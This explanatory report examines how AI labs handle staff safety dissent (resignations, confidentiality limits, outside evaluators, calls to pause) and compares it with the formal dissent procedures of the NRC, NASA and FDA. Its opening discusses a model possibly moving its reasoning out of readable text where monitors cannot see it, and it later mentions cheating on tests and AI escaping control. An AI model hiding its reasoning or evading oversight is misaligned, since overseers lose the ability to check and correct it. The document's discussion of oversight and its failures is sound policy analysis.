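Suppose an older model writes 2,000 words of reasoning before it solves a hard problem, and a new one does better with 200. The new model may have learned to be concise, or it may do many more rounds of calculation between words, so that most of its reasoning happens where nobody can read it. The 200 words could look the same in both cases. Someone who knew the model's design could judge much better how much hidden reasoning was possible, but OpenAI guards that information more closely than almost anything else.

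On the public argument about Astra, The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. They based this mostly on its behaviour and a news story. An OpenAI employee who knew the design could have told them whether they were right, but only by revealing what the company was trying to protect.

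Outsiders can get part of the answer without seeing the model's design. They can give a model tasks in which it might cheat, and count how often someone reading its written reasoning catches it. OpenAI has released tests that measure how well people can monitor a model. But these tests require a working model, and Balesni was worried about designs that companies might adopt next. An expert would have to know what the companies were planning in order to judge those designs.

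Anthropic's agreement with METR doesn't solve this problem either. It lets researchers talk to METR about almost anything except model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. An Anthropic researcher with Balesni's concern therefore couldn't tell METR about the designs that caused it.

The researcher in the invented case, who thinks a test for biological weapons risk was too weak, has a similar difficulty. The researcher could say so publicly, but showing it would require revealing the questions and the model's answers, which are confidential and might help someone make a weapon.

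The best solution is probably a reviewer who can see the secrets and keep them. The EU has partly done this. The 2025 chain-of-thought paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models, and under the EU's code of practice that report goes to the AI Office, according to The Next Web. At companies that use private evaluators, the rules the three asked for would also help. If OpenAI listed what staff may tell METR and which apps they may use, an investigator could check whether Korbak had followed the list. Without such a list, the company and its researchers can both sincerely believe they kept to the arrangement.

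### What contracts allow people to say

Confidentiality agreements forbid researchers from disclosing the company's private information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them from criticising the company, even when the criticism contains no secrets.

OpenAI once asked departing staff to accept non-disparagement terms, and former employees wrote in a letter hosted by The Decoder (2024) that refusing could have cost them millions of dollars in equity. A spokesperson said that in May 2024 OpenAI had voided these terms for all current and former employees, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Whistleblowers then complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also penalise people for going to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked for copies of the agreements, but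 his office had not received them by early August 2024.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to impose non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement that contained a non-disparagement clause would still let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause existed. This commitment is better than a promise not to enforce an existing clause, because an employee who reads a ban on criticism in a contract may obey it without testing whether the company would sue.

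Neither change affects confidentiality. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, credited the company in June 2024 with dropping its non-disparagement terms. But he warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" if they disclosed something. It is therefore much safer for a researcher at either company to say "I think this test was too weak" than to publish the test.

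That helps people whose complaint is about a company's culture, since they can make it without revealing secrets, but it helps much less in a dispute about an evaluation, because the evidence is secret.

### What Coxon and Robinson disputed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. In posts that spread far beyond the AI industry, he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", according to a *New York Times* story reprinted in *The Irish Times*. He did not want to be part of a race to build self-improving AI, because he thought it could escape control and threaten humanity. He also warned that some AI researchers believed their own products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

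Coxon disputed the decision to keep racing, which is a judgement about the whole industry. Someone could accept every conclusion in Anthropic's Risk Report about its current models and still agree with him about where the race is heading. He described METR's August report on the Hugging Face breach as a shock, but said in an interview that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped. He could still be right, but for outsiders his resignation is better evidence of how seriously he took the danger than of how large it is.

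David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned around the start of October and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next, and that specific rules or new laws would not be enough to fix this.

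He objected in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wanted safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. He thought these had become necessary because the latest systems were far more capable and dangerous than those of six months earlier. He also thought that companies should not build significantly more capable models until new science could ensure they would behave safely when nobody was watching.

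Robinson helped write the rules, so his view that rules are not enough deserves some weight. He also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. OpenAI could answer this by naming a few such people. Its response, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports it, was instead about more work with external evaluators, better monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary.

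Some people close to OpenAI accepted much of the criticism. In a reply that thezvi quotes, Achiam called Robinson's central point about safety engineering "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment because it had given companies an excuse to ship products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" disagreed, calling the practice a massive success. He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have found that out through iterative deployment.

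Both can be right about different periods. Releasing a weak chatbot and fixing its mistakes is a way to learn without doing much harm. This approach becomes much less attractive once a single mistake can let hundreds of agents attack another company.

Money makes these resignations harder to interpret. Some readers replied to Robinson's essay that people who leave OpenAI or its competitors on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The request is reasonable, since wealthy former employees can afford to speak and may be looking for their next role. But any stock they still hold would usually give them a reason to stay quiet, and Robinson's finances don't affect whether his claim about aviation engineers is true.

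The more general a warning is, the harder it is to act on. When Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026, he published a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). That statement doesn't identify a test that outsiders could repeat or a decision they could question.

### Staff who organised without resigning

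More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, calling for slower AI development. Wang, whose colleagues credit her with coining the term "pacing" for this, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of the leading labs' staff. The total is impressive, but a signature shows only that someone shares a general worry.

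Staff talked more openly after Coxon resigned. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that he had taken "the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In 2025, he had co-written the internal review that agreed Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The two views are compatible because the review covered a single model, while his estimate covers everything the industry may build in ten years. But a reader of the company's risk reports could easily miss how worried their reviewers are about the future.

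The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to use such worries to put pressure on companies. It started informally. Its founders wanted better safeguards and a way for employees to act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September. She encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

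A company can dismiss one or a few dissenters much more easily than a large group, and members of a group can compare what their employers have told them. Collective pressure works best on commitments that everyone can read, such as a promise to admit outside auditors. It works less well in a dispute over one evaluation, because most members would not have seen the results and those who had could not lawfully share them.

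### What the companies did next

The week Coxon resigned, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Amodei also offered to let outside evaluators such as METR check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, and Altman promised to expand evaluators' access to OpenAI.

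thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point for this shift in opinion. He may have been, but the essay also followed the Hugging Face breach, the July letter and METR's report, and Amodei had argued publicly for regulating AI the year before. The order of events doesn't show which of these moved him, or whether he had already planned to write it.

The companies also had reasons to hesitate about a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year. The Irish Times reports that they feared that agreeing with each other to pause could break antitrust law, and that Chinese developers might overtake American companies that slowed down. An employee who wants a pause has to answer these arguments as well as the technical ones.

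Citing safety concerns, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week that it dismissed the three researchers. The Free Press Journal also reports that the company had introduced faster monitoring of its agents and required engineers to use tougher guardrails during tests. Some OpenAI employees had wanted similar changes for months, although the company has not said that it made them because staff asked.

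On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. An employee who thinks January is still too early would have to make that case through the same internal channels as before, or to the METR team in the office.

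## How do nuclear, space and drug agencies handle professional dissent?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all have formal procedures for staff who think a decision is technically wrong, even if nobody broke a rule. In each agency, dissenters can put their case in writing, get a written decision and appeal to the agency's top officials, but they can't veto the decision. An AI lab could copy most of these steps, but would find it harder to copy the scrutiny that agencies face from legislators and under public-records law.

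### Refusing to sign at the NRC

The NRC regulates civilian nuclear power. Before it issues a document such as a safety evaluation, the responsible staff sign to show that they agree, a step called concurrence. People who disagree while the document is still a draft can use the non-concurrence process.

An NRC directive (2020) lets a draft document's author, reviewers, contributors and intended signers file a non-concurrence, which is a formal objection to the draft. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors can't file. The employee normally has to discuss the problem informally first. If that fails, the employee fills in a form with the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and some alternatives. The employee's supervisor comments on the objection and may join it. The final approver is a senior manager one level above the document's signer.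 Employees can tick a box to request a written evaluation and the reasons for the decision.

The agency must complete the required steps before it issues the document, and managers must not hold the employee responsible for the delay. If the document goes to the commissioners who run the NRC, the form goes with it, so they see the objection before they decide. Anthropic's board, by contrast, normally receives staff comments on a Risk Report after the executives have approved it.

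The NRC also separates dissent from violation reports. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to its Inspector General, an internal watchdog. If an employee puts such an allegation on a non-concurrence form, the programme manager forwards it to the Inspector General and asks the employee to revise the form.

The process recently came up in a dispute over how inspectors decide whether a problem at a reactor is more than minor. NRC staff who proposed new criteria told the commissioners that they had considered an opposing view from a non-concurrence. The commissioners, who therefore knew of the objection, approved the criteria on 25 March, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

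### Challenging a settled position

Once the NRC has settled on a position, employees and contractors can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion". They can't file anonymously, but a manager can submit the opinion for someone who wants confidentiality. The NRC (2023) set out these steps in a directive:

1. The filer describes the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it and what the agency should do instead. The filer can also suggest people for a review panel.
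2. A programme manager checks that the dispute is eligible and may try to settle it informally.
3. The agency sets up a panel, normally of three experts, including one from the filer's list if there is one. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be the filer's boss or that person's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes people who helped form the disputed position.
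4. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the filer, does its own review and can consult outside experts, such as scientists at national laboratories. It then writes a report with recommendations.
5. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, makes the decision and explains it in enough detail for an independent reader to understand.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can't appeal.

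The main weakness is that the head of the office that took the disputed position also decides whether it was wrong. The panel's recommendations aren't binding, but the filer should get a copy of its report, so an office head who rejects the recommendations has to give reasons to someone who has read the report. OpenAI's track for safety concerns has no comparable rule about who reviews the science.

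The directive also tells the panel to ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives. This is a good rule, because a difficult colleague can still be right about a technical question. Filers can work on their case during office hours, but they have to carry out the final decision even if it goes against them.

The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. The filer can ask for its release, but management decides whether to publish it and what to redact. Anyone can also request it under the Freedom of Information Act, though legal exemptions may apply. If the agency releases a dissent about a document that is open for public comment, the official notice must mention the dissent.

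### Do NRC staff trust these procedures?

Few people use these agencies' formal dissent channels. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year but handles about ten or fewer formal dissents, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff may be settling most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file.

There is evidence that NRC employees feared using the agency's differing professional opinion process. In a 1994 survey, 25 percent of respondents thought the agency's climate favoured using it, while 40 percent did not. Some called filing "suicidal to your career". These figures appear in an internal study of reprisals included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study also describes considerable improvement. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in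 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, though it barely changed after 2009.

In 2015, about 62 percent of respondents said they would be willing to use one of the two formal procedures. About 15 percent said they would not, and 82 percent of that group gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. Around a third of all respondents thought using the procedures harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know whether it did.

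People who had filed described worse experiences. Government Executive (2014) reported that 25 percent of them said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision. The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the non-concurrence process in 2010. According to the reprisal study, the auditors confirmed that several people's performance scores had fallen in the rating period after they filed, but couldn't show that filing was the cause.

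In total, 2,132 of 2,802 employees completed a survey by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020). The formal dissent procedures were among the four topics, out of 13, on which fewer than half of the answers were favourable. Some of the other answers may have been "don't know", so this doesn't show that most staff distrusted the procedures. Non-supervisors rated them significantly lower than staff as a whole did, although they are the most likely to need them, since managers can often get a hearing without a formal procedure. Employees still felt comfortable disagreeing with colleagues, so the problem seems to lie more with the formal process than with open discussion.

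A written procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that people will feel safe using it, even with decades of practice and an explicit ban on reprisals. An AI lab that adopted such a procedure should survey the people who used it as well as staff in general, though it might have trouble publishing the results. The NRC redacted the filers' answers from its reprisal study because there were so few filers that readers might have worked out who said what.

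### The NRC's new deadlines

The NRC used to aim to resolve a differing professional opinion in 135 business days, or about six months, but often took longer. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant". Congress had told the agency in 2024 to keep any delay proportionate to the objection's safety importance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) made a similar recommendation and proposed more ways to resolve disputes before they escalate.

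In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target for resolving disputes to between 11 and 21 business days. The target for non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, is now 11 to 15. The agency screens each dispute for its importance to safety and checks whether it has already addressed the same issue. Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish.

Giving reviewers time to do the work is an obvious improvement. There is little evidence so far for King's claim that the reviews will be just as thorough. The agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. The 2023 directive gave the panel alone 75 business days to report on a differing professional opinion, so the agency must now expect much less work from panels or use them less often.

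Screening also has a drawback when people disagree about how important a problem is. If a screener decides that a complaint about a biology test is minor because the model scored low on that test, the screener has relied on the disputed test.

The dissent programme may also lose some of its independence. The Office of Enforcement ran it, and the office's director helped choose the panels. Morgan Lewis's *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) reports that Enforcement will no longer be a separate office and that its staff will move into other parts of the agency.

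Congress can ask an agency what its dissenters said. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 18 September, lawmakers gave the NRC 15 days to provide information about its rewriting of safety rules, including non-concurrences (formal staff dissents). A senator who reads a dissent can question the agency's leaders about it at a hearing, even if the agency has already rejected it.

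### NASA's technical authorities

NASA's current arrangements for handling dissent grew out of two space shuttle disasters that each killed seven astronauts. The night before Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

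In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not try to get them, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. Investigators found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show it was safe. They recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme.

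NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health. Their funding doesn't come from the projects they oversee, so a project manager can't cut the budget of an engineer who objects. The technical authorities must formally agree before a project accepts a significant safety risk. If human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk (such as astronauts) or their representative must also consent.

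At NASA, any team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent, which needs a sound technical reason. Both sides then write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their different positions and what each recommends. They send it to the next level of management, which decides. The dissenter can keep appealing as far as NASA's administrator. The written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records, but NASA doesn't routinely publish it.

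The joint account may be the most useful part for an AI lab. In the invented case, the researcher and the evaluation team would probably agree on the score, the number of attempts and the lack of tools. They might disagree only about how much tools would raise the score. An executive could understand that disagreement in a few minutes and order a test to settle it.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might fall off part of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not press them further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight can't show that the risk was small. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew who disagreed and why.

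### The FDA's dispute over eteplirsen

FDA staff first take a scientific dispute through the management of their own centre, such as the one that reviews drugs. They can then appeal to the agency, where a board of senior officials examines how the centre handled the dispute and advises the commissioner, who makes the final decision.

The best-known case concerns eteplirsen, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. The FDA can grant accelerated approval if a drug's effect on a biological marker is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit for patients. In 12 boys, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 percent of normal after 48 weeks of treatment. The FDA's reviewers thought this was far too little to make a benefit likely. They also doubted the company's comparison of another 12 treated boys with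 untreated patients from elsewhere.

Janet Woodcock, who directed the drug centre, decided in July 2016 to approve eteplirsen anyway. She thought even a small amount of dystrophin might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for a rare and fatal disease. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, appealed, arguing that the evidence did not meet the legal standard and that approval would encourage other companies to submit weak evidence. Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist and the board's chair, shared his doubts about the drug.

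The commissioner, Robert Califf, ruled against Unger in September. He found that Woodcock had considered the opposing views, and deferred to her scientific judgement. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published Unger's appeal, the board's findings and Califf's reasons. Outsiders could read the dispute in the participants' own words, and doctors could see how weak many of the agency's experts thought the evidence was before prescribing the drug.

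Unger had a right of appeal, but the commissioner mostly left the science to the official whose judgement Unger was appealing. A lab's board could easily do the same by confirming that the executives had listened to a researcher and then deferring to them on whether the test was adequate. If a board wants an appeal to address the science, it has to appoint someone who can judge it.

Later evidence has not shown that Woodcock was right. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against authorising eteplirsen in 2018. Studies without a placebo group suggested that treated boys declined more slowly, but such comparisons can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. The FDA required a confirmatory trial, which was due to finish in 2020 but was still running in 2024. The FDA also approved two similar drugs from the same company, golodirsen and casimersen, based on dystrophin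 levels. In November 2025, the company announced that a placebo-controlled trial of those two drugs had missed its main goal. That result supports Unger's concern about relying on small changes in dystrophin, though it doesn't settle whether eteplirsen works.

| | NRC | NASA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dissent | A form with reasons and alternatives | An account that both sides write together | A written appeal |
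| Review from outside the chain of command | A panel, normally with one member from the filer's list | Technical authorities with separate funding | A board that examines how the centre handled the dispute |
| Reasoned answer | From the head of the office that took the position | From the next level of management | From the centre, then the commissioner |
| Final appeal | Executive director or commissioners | Administrator | Commissioner |
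| Public record | At management's discretion or through a records request | Not routine | Published in the eteplirsen case |

### What could a private lab copy?

A lab could start using written dissents and reasoned answers almost immediately. In the invented case, the researcher might write: "The model had no tools. I expect tools to raise its score above the threshold. Please run 100 questions with tools before release." The executives would still make the decision, but they would have to either order the test or explain in a page why they thought it was unnecessary.

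An AI lab would find it harder than the NRC to appoint independent reviewers. The NRC can choose panel members from offices that had no part in a decision, and they don't profit when a power company gets its licence. Staff throughout an AI lab may own shares whose value depends on the next release, so a panel made up entirely of employees could have a financial interest in the outcome even if its members came from different teams. The lab could appoint one person from another team, one from the dissenter's list and one outside evaluator who already has access to its models. At Anthropic, the outside evaluator could come from METR for some subjects and from a biosecurity organisation for a weapons test.

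The last appeal could go to a committee of the board, with the panel's report attached. This would be weaker than an appeal to the NRC's commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms to serve the public, because a lab's directors also have a duty to the company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could hear the appeal instead, since its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

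Of the agencies' dissent practices, keeping a public record depends most on their being government bodies. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get a private lab's dissent files, and a lab can refuse an informal request from Congress. A lab could promise to publish a short summary of every unresolved dissent with its risk assessment, as Anthropic did with its internal team's review in 2025, but it could drop that promise when a dissent became embarrassing. A law could solve this by requiring labs to give unresolved dissents to a regulator, which could keep the technical details secret.

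Published proposals for AI companies already include parts of such a procedure. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* proposes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and serves as a contact point for whistleblowers. The team could run the dissent process and check that objections reach the directors unedited, though it would need scientists to judge a disputed test. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that senior managers can capture it. His proposal, the anonymous route in the "Right to Warn" letter and the appeal that AIWI wants at OpenAI would together cover most of what the NRC offers, but not the dissenter's right to suggest a panel member.

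### Delay, leaks and tactical use

Companies would reasonably object to a procedure that took six months, because a lab may release several models in that time. The NRC's new targets weaken this objection. Eleven business days is about as long as the two extra weeks of testing the hypothetical researcher wanted, and the lab could run that test while it prepared the release.

Not every dissent needs to hold up a release. A short hold is much easier to justify when a lab plans to publish a model's weights, because anyone can keep a copy. A lab that offers the model through its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after a bad review, although users may already have done some harm. A hold is also easier to justify for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single misuse could kill many people.

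Leaks are also a serious concern, since a good written dissent may explain exactly how to get past a safeguard. The NRC limits access to dissent files while a case is open. A lab could do the same, then publish only a summary. A formal procedure might reduce leaks by giving researchers an approved way to consult an outside expert. Written permission that named the expert and the subject would leave less room for disputes like the one over OpenAI's three dismissals.

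Someone could also use the procedure tactically, for example by filing a dissent against every release to slow AI development. Many AI company employees want development to slow, so a lab might well receive more than the NRC's ten dissents a year. The lab could adopt the NRC's rule that nobody can reopen a settled issue without significant new information. It could also require dissenters to name a specific claim they dispute and, where possible, a result that would change their mind. A researcher with a real doubt about a biology test could do this in an afternoon, but it would be harder for someone who opposes all frontier AI. That person could take their objection to the board as a question of company strategy.
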